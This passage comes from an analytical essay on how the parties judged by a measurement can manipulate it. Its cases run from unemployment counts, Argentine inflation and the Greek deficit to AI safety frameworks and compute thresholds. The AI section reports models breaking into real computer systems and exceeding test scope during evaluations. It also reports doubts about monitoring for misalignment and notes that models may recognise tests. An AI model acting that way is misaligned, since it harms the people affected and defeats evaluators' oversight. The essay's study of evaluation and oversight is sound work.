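The essay's other main remedy is to give every major evaluation an expiry date, after which it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. This would rightly put the burden of proof on those who want to keep the test, since a benchmark that regulators and buyers know well tends to stay in use long after researchers have lost faith in it. But a date is a poor guide to when a test fails, because questions can leak in the first week and a well-guarded test may stay sound for years. If a test lapses before its replacement is ready, any duty that depends on it may lapse as well.

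Gasser and colleagues also list warning signs, including sudden saturation and gains on a benchmark that do not appear in real use. These seem a better reason to retire a test than a set date. An evaluator could write a small batch of new questions every few months, run them beside the old ones and withdraw the old test once the two scores differ by more than a stated amount. This would detect memorised answers with fairly little work. It would not detect a model that recognised both sets as a test, since the model would behave equally well on each.

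## When those judged by a number also produce it

New test questions are useful only if whoever runs the test reports the results honestly. AI developers often run the evaluations that determine which safeguards they need. Governments have the same conflict of interest when they publish the figures that voters and lenders use to judge them.

A government or company that wants a better figure can openly change the definition, so that the new figure is accurate but measures something slightly different (lawful redefinition). It can also publish true figures but withhold the ones that look bad (selective disclosure), or publish a figure that its own data don't support (falsification). Outsiders need different evidence to detect each practice.

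China used the first two with one indicator. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 in its cities reached 21.3% in June 2023, and in August the statistics bureau stopped publishing the rate. It resumed in January 2024 with a definition that left out students, and reported 14.9% for December. There is a reasonable case for leaving out students. The bureau also announced both steps, so anyone could see that figures were missing, whereas falsified figures would have left no visible gap.

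### Britain's claimant count

In 1979 Britain's monthly unemployment figure was a count of people registered for work at jobcentres and careers offices. It came from administrative records, so the total could change whenever the government changed who had to register or who could claim benefits. The table shows the changes that the government listed in Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament, and its estimates of their effects.

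| Date | Change | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Claimants attend benefit offices fortnightly | +20,000 |
| November 1981 | Higher long-term benefit for some men over 60 | −37,000 over a year |
| October 1982 | Count benefit claimants instead of people registered at jobcentres | −190,000 |
| April to August 1983 | Men mainly aged 60 and over no longer have to attend | −162,000 |
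| July 1985 | Correction of records in Northern Ireland | about −5,000 |
| March 1986 | Compile the count two weeks later | −55,000 |

The 1982 change followed a decision to make registration at jobcentres voluntary, which would have left the old count incomplete. The new count left out 135,000 people who had registered but did not claim benefits. More accurate computer records removed another 78,000, and including severely disabled people added 23,000.

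Together, the changes in the table removed about 430,000 people from a count that was a little over three million in 1986. The 430,000 figure is rough because it adds estimates that apply to different dates.

The government and its critics disagreed about how many changes there had been. In Hansard (1988), a minister said the method had changed only twice, with the switch to claimants in 1982 and the two-week delay in 1986. A table by Radical Statistics, a group of statisticians critical of official practice, has twenty entries up to June 1988. By the mid-1990s critics had counted more than thirty changes. In Hansard (1996), the government acknowledged nine that were large enough to require recalculating the series.

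Most of the disagreement was about whether to include changes to benefit rules. In October 1986, for example, the government began to test more strictly whether claimants were available for work. Radical Statistics estimates that this reduced the number of claimants by 95,000 after one year and 120,000 after two. The minister could leave this change out because the method was still to count claimants, but anyone who used the figure to judge unemployment would have been misled.

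Critics pointed out that nearly all the changes reduced the count. This is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that ministers set out to improve the figure. A government that wants to spend less on benefits will restrict who can claim them, and that lowers a count of claimants whether or not ministers care about it.

Official statisticians dealt with the changes by recalculating earlier years on the current basis, which made the published trend consistent. This took similar people out of the earlier years rather than restoring those whom the changes had removed. Tim Holt, the head of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), refused to estimate the count under the 1979 rules. In a letter printed in Hansard (1996), he argued that this would require speculation about how people would have behaved if those rules had still applied. That is a fair point, but his refusal left the public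 without an official answer to a question many people were asking.

The changes did not hide the rise in unemployment, since even the official count of claimants rose from 1,067,400 in June 1979 to 2,415,500 in December 1994 (Hansard, 1995). They probably did more to damage trust in the figures. An MP told the Commons that a Royal Statistical Society report had found that the public did not believe the unemployment figures, and had recommended basing the monthly figures on the Labour Force Survey. The minister disputed that summary (Hansard, 1995).

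That survey, which resembles the American one, had used the same international definition since 1984. In April 1998 the ONS began to publish its results monthly, as three-month averages, and Hansard (1998) records that it continued to publish the claimant count as well. When a Scottish economic journal was switching to the survey figures, McGregor (1999) explained that they were much less sensitive to changes in benefit rules. At the time the survey put unemployment at about 1.8 million, compared with about 1.4 million claimants. The survey rate is still the headline measure.

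### Argentina's consumer price index

Argentina's government interfered with the price data themselves. Cavallo (2021), a set of lecture slides by the economist who built the best-known alternative index, describes government attempts to find out which shops the statistical institute, INDEC, was collecting prices from. INDEC kept the list of shops confidential for the same reason that French statisticians did. Early in 2007 the government replaced Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index and had refused to hand over the shops' names. Official inflation then stayed near 10% or below for years, while private estimates were around 20% or higher.

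The government had a direct financial interest in the index because much of its peso debt was linked to it. According to Cavallo's slides, official inflation averaged 8.5% a year between 2007 and 2011, while an index based on online prices rose by 20.1% a year. At those rates, the principal of a linked 100-peso bond would grow in four years to 139 pesos under the official index and 208 under the online one, so the holder would lose a third of what was due. But lower inflation figures could also make real growth look higher, which would increase what the government owed on its GDP-linked securities.

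Private economists had doubted the official figures from the start, but the government could dismiss their estimates as the work of opponents. In 2011 it fined several consultancies for publishing their own inflation figures. Online prices were harder to dismiss because anyone could see them. Software recorded the price of each product on supermarket websites every day. According to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017), a history on the project's website, the first indices combined prices from two large supermarkets in Buenos Aires, using the methods INDEC had used before the intervention, so a gap between the online and official indices was unlikely to come from a different formula.

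Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, tested whether supermarket prices track overall inflation even though they leave out rent, bus fares and school fees. The study used online prices from the largest supermarket in each of five countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, the online index closely followed official inflation in level and timing. Only Argentina had a large gap. If the method caused that gap, it would have to fail in Argentina but work in the other four countries, including Venezuela, where inflation was also high.

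The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data, so it could not easily ignore the problem. In February 2013 it censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP figures, the first time it had censured any country. Argentina introduced a new price index in 2014, but confidence did not return until a new government took office in December 2015 and suspended publication of the index while INDEC rebuilt it. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016. Years of price data are permanently damaged, and INDEC now advises readers to treat its figures for 2007 to 2015 with caution.

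The government could also influence Cavallo's index. In February 2013 it persuaded the big supermarkets to freeze their prices for two months. Most of the index's online data came from large shops like these, so the freeze would have lowered the index more than it lowered living costs.

### Greece's 2009 deficit

The estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit changed several times, and people who cite only the first and last figures tend to exaggerate how much of the change was due to falsification.

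| Date | 2009 deficit (% of GDP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 3.7 | Government forecast |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | New government's forecast |
| April 2010 | 13.6 | First full-year figure; Eurostat expressed a reservation |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | Revised figure; Eurostat accepted it |

Later revisions have left the figure at about 15%.

The largest revision to Greece's 2009 deficit, from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP, was between two forecasts. The first was far too optimistic and perhaps dishonest, but the recession and a surge of spending before the October election also made the true deficit larger. The figures for 2008 are better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when they were reported. In October 2009 Greece revised its 2008 deficit from 5.0% to 7.7% of GDP, and by November 2010 the figure was 9.4%. In January 2010 the European Commission reported that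 Greek authorities had deliberately misreported figures. Some of the later revisions corrected the government's accounts by including loss-making public companies that had been left out.

Andreas Georgiou, an economist who had worked at the IMF for two decades, became head of Greece's new statistical authority in August 2010. The office produced the 15.4% figure that November, and Eurostat accepted this and every later set of deficit figures produced under Georgiou without reservation. But in 2011 a member of the authority's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsher spending cuts. In 2013 prosecutors charged Georgiou with making false statements and causing a huge loss to the state, which carried a possible life sentence.

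The timing alone makes the accusation implausible. The published deficit was already 13.6% when Greece agreed its first rescue loan in May 2010, three months before Georgiou took office. Judges dismissed the main charges several times, but other officials revived them until the Supreme Court ended that case in 2019. In a separate case, an appeal court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence in 2017 for breach of duty, because he had sent the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a board vote.

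Greek officials whose figures had been wrong never faced a comparable prosecution. A statistician watching this would have learned that correcting a figure can be riskier than leaving it alone.

### Night lights and reported growth

Argentina and Greece attracted attention because lenders cared about their figures. Many countries have no online price index or Eurostat to check their figures, but satellites photograph all of them at night. Their lights generally get brighter as their economies grow, and a finance ministry cannot easily fake them.

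*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez 2022) uses night-time lights to compare growth figures from democracies and autocracies. It estimates the percentage rise in reported GDP when a country's lights become 1% brighter. Suppose a 10% increase in light goes with 3% reported growth in democracies and 4% in autocracies. Either the autocracies' output grows more for the same increase in light, or they overstate their growth by a third.

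Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 3.7% would be reported as 5%. Over twenty years, the economy would appear to grow 2.7-fold when it had grown 2.1-fold. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, an earlier comparison of growth figures with night lights, also found that dictatorships exaggerate their growth.

The main objection is that autocracies may differ in ways that affect how much light they give off. An economy based on oil or heavy industry, or one where many homes lack electricity, might grow a good deal without becoming much brighter. Martinez (2017), an earlier version of the paper, tests for differences in economic structure, electrification, urbanisation and the quality of the statistical office, and finds none of them explains the pattern.

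Some of the best evidence comes from changes in the incentive to exaggerate. The gap is larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country becomes ineligible for certain foreign aid. Poor countries lose that aid when their income rises above a threshold, so they have a reason not to exaggerate growth while they still qualify. An oil industry can't explain why the gap widens once they lose eligibility, although losing aid might change an economy in other ways.

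In an interview published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says the exaggeration in reported growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which no outsider can check. It doesn't appear in foreign trade, where the trading partner keeps its own record of each shipment.

This is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average, but light data are too noisy to show that a particular country does. The method also uses democracies as its baseline, so it would miss any exaggeration they share.

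### Developers who judge their own models

The leading AI developers have each published a frontier safety framework of the kind that California now requires. Under the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each company judges its own results. OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's framework works similarly, with early-warning tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches a critical level.

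Developers can also redefine the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's safety policy since its previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Disclosing such changes is better than making them quietly, and an old threshold may have been badly drafted. But outsiders can tell how much a change matters only if the company also reports how its models would have fared under the old threshold. That should be easier than solving Holt's problem, because a test result doesn't depend on how thousands of people respond to benefit rules.

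A company can also change what it must do when a trigger is reached. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, a threshold protects the public less if the company can cross it and carry on.

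METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and its summary of the survey counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field. The miscount looks like a mistake rather than falsification, but readers of the published summary could not have found it.

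METR's later reviews drew on different evidence, and Anthropic had different rights over the text.

| Review in 2026 | Evidence METR used | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly Anthropic's own information, plus a few METR tests | Could review and edit it |
| October, misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact it; made no redactions |
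| November, automated research | Internal report and extensive other company data | Could redact non-public information |

For the September review, METR (2026) received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an employee. METR hadn't run the benchmarks itself, so the large number of scores can make the checking look more thorough than it was.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate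 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Because of this selective disclosure, they would have reached a more favourable view from the public version alone. They could not check the internal report against the company's logs or test results, so they had to assume it described them accurately.

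Anthropic gave METR much more access soon afterwards. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from mid-October six METR staff could use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto the risk analysis they published. The next month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

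That disagreement matters more for a policy trigger than the agreement about overall risk does. The threshold is supposed to provide warning before the risk becomes high, so a developer can be right that its models are safe for now but wrong that they are still below the threshold.

The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the omitted material, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions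 make METR's work hard for others to verify.

Anthropic's reason is credible, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger the study was about. Statistical offices also keep individual firms' returns secret, but their staff can check those returns and have no stake in what they show. METR's staff can now do some of that checking. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they are too few, have social ties to people at AI companies and depend on access that Anthropic can withdraw. Those are serious weaknesses, though METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

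Preparing records for outside scrutiny has already led Anthropic to correct one of its own counts. In July the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

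### Signals that developers do not control

Online prices and night lights are useful because someone other than the government collects them and the government can't easily change them. Researchers could also compare them with official figures in places where they had reason to trust those figures. An indicator of AI progress would ideally have the same properties.

Outside tests of released models are the closest equivalent to online prices, because anyone with an account can run them. Suppose five developers each report a score of about 80% on a benchmark, and an independent tester gets between 77% and 81% for four of their models but only 62% for the fifth. Even if the test is imperfect, the fifth developer should explain the gap. It may simply have given its model more time or better tools. A tester can check this by repeating the developer's stated method, much as the online index used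 INDEC's old methods.

A public body can go further by testing a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access turned on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The public first learned of this from the institute, which published it in August. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), from the model's developer, Anthropic, followed in October.

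Outside tests have limits, though. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model without its developer's help, and the models that automate the developer's own research may be unreleased.

Satellite images of data centres look like the obvious equivalent of night lights. A developer can't hide a large building, and analysts can estimate its power supply from its cooling equipment and electrical substations, and from that roughly how many chips it holds. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 of them. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed the whole site would perform about 2.8 × 10^20 a second and could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in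 about four days.

An image therefore can't show whether a developer crossed the threshold, because the same building might have been used those four days to answer customers' questions. It can show that a company's claim about its total computing capacity is impossible, or that a developer has far more capacity than it has disclosed. This helps in checking promises about growth in computing power, but not in judging what a model can do or whether its safeguards work.

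Martinez's finding about trade suggests a way to choose which AI figures to trust. A cloud company records the computing time it sells to a developer, and a chipmaker records how many chips it delivers. Comparing these records with the developer's own could expose misreported training compute. No outside company has matching records for the developer's internal tests and monitoring logs, so outside evaluators with limited time should probably check those first.

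## Keeping thresholds up to date

An outdated threshold can trigger a policy in the wrong cases even when the figure compared with it is accurate. If a law sets a threshold as a fixed number and the quantity it applies to keeps growing, the law covers more and more cases without being amended.

### Income limits for taxing Social Security

In 1983 Congress decided to tax Social Security benefits, but only for people with fairly high incomes. From 1984, up to half of a single person's benefits became taxable once half of those benefits plus their other income passed $25,000. The limit for a married couple was $32,000. In 1993 Congress added higher limits of $34,000 for single people and $44,000 for couples, above which up to 85% of benefits are taxable. Congress didn't link any of the four limits to prices, and they are all the same today.

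Fewer than one in ten Social Security recipients paid tax on their benefits in 1984. About half paid it before 2025, when a temporary deduction for people aged 65 and over exempted some of them. Prices have roughly tripled since 1984, so the $25,000 income limit would now be above $75,000 if it had kept pace.

Benefits, by contrast, have risen automatically with the consumer price index since 1975. A retiree can therefore cross the limit without becoming better off. Someone who had $6,000 in benefits and a private pension of $15,000 in 1984 had an income of $18,000 under the test. If prices and both payments triple, the income is $54,000, well above both limits for a single person, but it buys no more than before.

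Congress seems to have anticipated this, since the forecasts for the 1983 law included the growing revenue. Legislators can tighten a rule without another vote by leaving its threshold unchanged.

### Export limits on computers

The United States did update its export limits on computers, though not smoothly. From 1991 it measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the design of its processors. A machine counted as a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS in 1991 and at 1,500 from 1994. The government then sorted countries into four groups with different limits. The table shows the speed above which sellers needed a licence to supply civilian buyers in the group that included China, Russia and India.

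| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, equivalent to doubling about every 16 months. But it did not change for almost four years, and then the government raised it five times in two and a half years.

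A separate rule shows how such delays can leave a threshold out of date. Under a 1997 law, sellers had to notify the government before sending these countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and Congress had 180 days to review any increase in that figure. President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 in July 1999. In August, before the increase took effect, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer above the old limit. Apple used this in an advertisement that showed the machine surrounded by tanks. Congress later cut the review period to 60 days.

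Ordinary computers had passed the old limits, but a machine that could help design a weapon in 1995 could still do so in 2002. The government raised the limits largely because it could no longer control the sale of machines that offices everywhere were buying. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised officials for not studying closely enough what buyers could do with faster machines.

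By 2000 the same auditors had concluded that the controls were ineffective, because a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit. The measure also did not distinguish well between specialised supercomputers and machines built with ordinary processors. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance", which multiplies trillions of high-precision operations per second by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for other processors. Vector processors apply one operation to a long list of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers. The new limit was 0.75, so a machine with vector processors reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and one with ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

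The new measure was better at picking out unusual machines, but the government has had to raise its limit several times too.

### How many models will pass the compute thresholds

Training compute has grown even faster than computer speeds did in the 1990s. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They first projected the total computing power used for AI. One source suggested that it would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year, and another suggested 6.3. They took a weighted average of about 4.1, giving the lower figure three times as much weight.

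They then assumed that 40% of this computing power would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of it. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

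| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The last row shows how many models would be covered by a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run. The number hardly changes, mostly because of the assumptions. In a typical run of the calculation, the largest model takes about 16% of the year's training compute. If the models within a factor of ten of it are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is about 39% of the largest. Together they take 90% of the compute, so there must be about 0.9 / (0.16 × 0.39), or 14, of them. Total compute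 isn't part of this calculation, so its growth doesn't affect the count. The count would fall to about 8 if the largest model took 30% of the year's compute.

Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their intervals. They had used data from the same years to build the method, so this supports it less than a test on other years would.

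Later counts are a better test of Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models from twelve developers that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP, up to about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which gives 34 at the midpoint. However, Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it could not confidently rule out 22 more models. It put only two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, while the forecast implied three or four by then.

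Outsiders can't yet check the forecast for 2026 with much confidence, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. The assumption about growth in total computing power still looks reasonable. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and chips are also getting better. The share of computing power that goes into training is harder to judge.

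Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The database also leaves out many less prominent models, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high. The European law could still cover fewer models than forecast, since some never reach the European market.

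### The same capability with less compute

So far this looks like the Social Security problem, and the remedy would be to raise the threshold. But developers also keep finding ways to get more from each operation, which is a reason to lower it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Korinek and McKelvey estimate a slightly faster rate, with the computing power needed for a given performance falling by two-thirds a year.

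EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. At the nine-month rate, a developer would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP three years later to match the performance of a 10^25 FLOP model from that date. At Korinek and McKelvey's rate, the developer would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. These rates are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly.

Individual models can beat the average by a wide margin. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost four times the European threshold. Five months after Llama came out, DeepSeek released V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, and did better than Llama on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

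Congress can use a price index to keep an income limit at the same real value. No such index exists for training compute, because a regulator has to choose what to hold constant. By December 2026, the EU would have had to lower its threshold from 10^25 to about 6 × 10^23 to keep covering the same capability, or raise it to 6.4 × 10^26 to keep it at the same distance from the largest models, assuming their training compute grew fourfold a year. After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 1,000.

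The computation a model does when it is used makes training compute an even weaker proxy for capability. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 10^14 operations, but if the model first reasons through 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10^16. The extra reasoning can make the model much better at hard problems without changing its training compute.

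Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time and the user can recognise a success, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone trying to break into a computer, for example, knows when an attempt has worked. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how much its user can spend on running it, which a figure calculated before release does not measure. Users are also getting much more computation for running models. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

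### Hooker's criticism and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict which abilities it will have. Developers can also improve a model with better data, tools or extra computation when it is used, and little of this counts toward the threshold.

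Hooker also pointed out that small models often outperform much larger ones. Models with 13 billion parameters or fewer were by then beating BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. Meta's Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly twice as much as BLOOM. DeepSeek's V3 is better evidence for Hooker's argument.

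CERRE (2025), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, also criticises the AI Act for relying on a one-dimensional threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised similar doubts when he vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold too.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply with Heim and Koessler's earlier argument that a threshold need only be a first filter for choosing which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without such a filter, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which large companies could afford and start-ups could not. It also argues that other filters, such as the number of users, are worse because they are available only after release.

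The reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since including one only leads to an unnecessary test. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which might not be tested at all, and efficiency gains make such models more likely. Transformer suggests that regulators could also count reinforcement learning or computation at the time of use, or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold. It admits that the last option is "a bit of a fudge". Under that option, a regulator would need to test a model's capability to know whether the rule applied, and the filter was supposed to avoid that expense.

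The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 partly solves this problem for the EU. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that listed the criteria for designation among the Commission's lower priorities for the year.

Even harmless models take up regulators' time once they are above the threshold. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the forecast of 77 models by the end of 2026 is right and most of them are on sale in Europe, each staff member would have about two models to cover.

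The fixed threshold has also become a less reliable way to spare small firms. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that, with the chips of the time, it took about $10 million of computing to reach 10^25 FLOP and $104 million to reach 10^26, including a 50% allowance for failed runs and other problems. Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating many more companies than it expected. As chips improve, the same number of operations costs less, so the threshold applies to smaller companies each year.

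### Who may change the threshold

| Law | Who can start a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends changes each year | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | No separate procedure apparent for the threshold | Probably the legislature |

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission could therefore complete a change within a year, but the law sets no deadline for deciding that one is necessary.

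California gives officials less power. By January 2027 and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt the changes. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make those changes by regulation. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which was vetoed, would have gone further by requiring a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model each year.

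New York's law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says that the office can adopt rules to implement the law. Such a general power would not normally let officials change a number written into the law, so changing the threshold probably requires a vote of the legislature.

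The European procedure is the quickest of the three, but it has not yet changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision. By the following April the Commission had still not committed itself, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The threshold in the law was still 10^25 in September.

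### Automatic and discretionary updating

A common problem with discretion is that the people who press hardest for a change tend to be those who would gain from it, as the European case illustrates. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 and to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Either request might be reasonable, but both would reduce the number of models covered, and nobody with a similar commercial interest was asking for a lower threshold.

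Officials may also leave a threshold unchanged, which extends the duties to more companies every year. People who want broader AI regulation may welcome this, but a regulator with a small staff may end up examining every model superficially.

An automatic formula avoids both lobbying and delay. Kumar and Manning describe one in which a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and covers any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. Developers would know the threshold for the next quarter, and the number of covered models would probably stay manageable.

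But one company could then change the threshold for all the others. If the largest training run went from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 would no longer need testing, even if an identical one had needed it the week before. The regulator would also have to know how much compute was used to train the largest model, which its developer may prefer to keep secret. Worst of all, the formula would keep raising the threshold while dangerous abilities became available with less compute.

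A mistake in a formula can also do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. When Congress made Social Security increases automatic in 1972, its formula counted inflation twice for future retirees. The formula rose with prices, and so did the wages it was applied to. Inflation was high in the 1970s, so starting benefits grew much faster than Congress had intended, until it changed the formula in 1977. People born just too late for the old formula got noticeably less than those a little older, and complained about it for years.

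Transformer's essay suggests tying updates to evidence about danger instead. Regulators would test the models above the threshold and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. This seems the best basis for raising a threshold, because regulators would have to check for danger, which the American auditors thought officials had neglected to do in the 1990s. The threshold would also stop rising once the tests found something dangerous. Anthropic's models have already broken into real computer systems during testing, so an increase would be hard to justify on these grounds, at least for cyberattacks.

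In its answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that it could add thresholds as well as adjust the existing one. It could, for example, keep 10^25 for notification and a short set of tests, and reserve its most thorough examinations for models above a higher threshold that it reviewed every year. Its staff could then concentrate on the largest models while keeping track of the others above 10^25, although a model like DeepSeek's V3 would still be below both thresholds.

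## Who produces the numbers and what protects them

Any threshold depends on reliable figures, and anyone the threshold affects has a reason to pressure the people who produce those figures. Statistical offices have long faced this problem and have acquired several protections against it, but the bodies that measure AI have only a few of these.

### What each protection is for

The best-known list of protections is the UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014). European statisticians drafted the first version in the early 1990s, when formerly communist countries were rebuilding their statistical offices. Under the principles, offices should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and publish them. Outsiders can then repeat a calculation, as economists did when they built an online price index for Argentina. An office may also speak up when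 someone misuses its figures.

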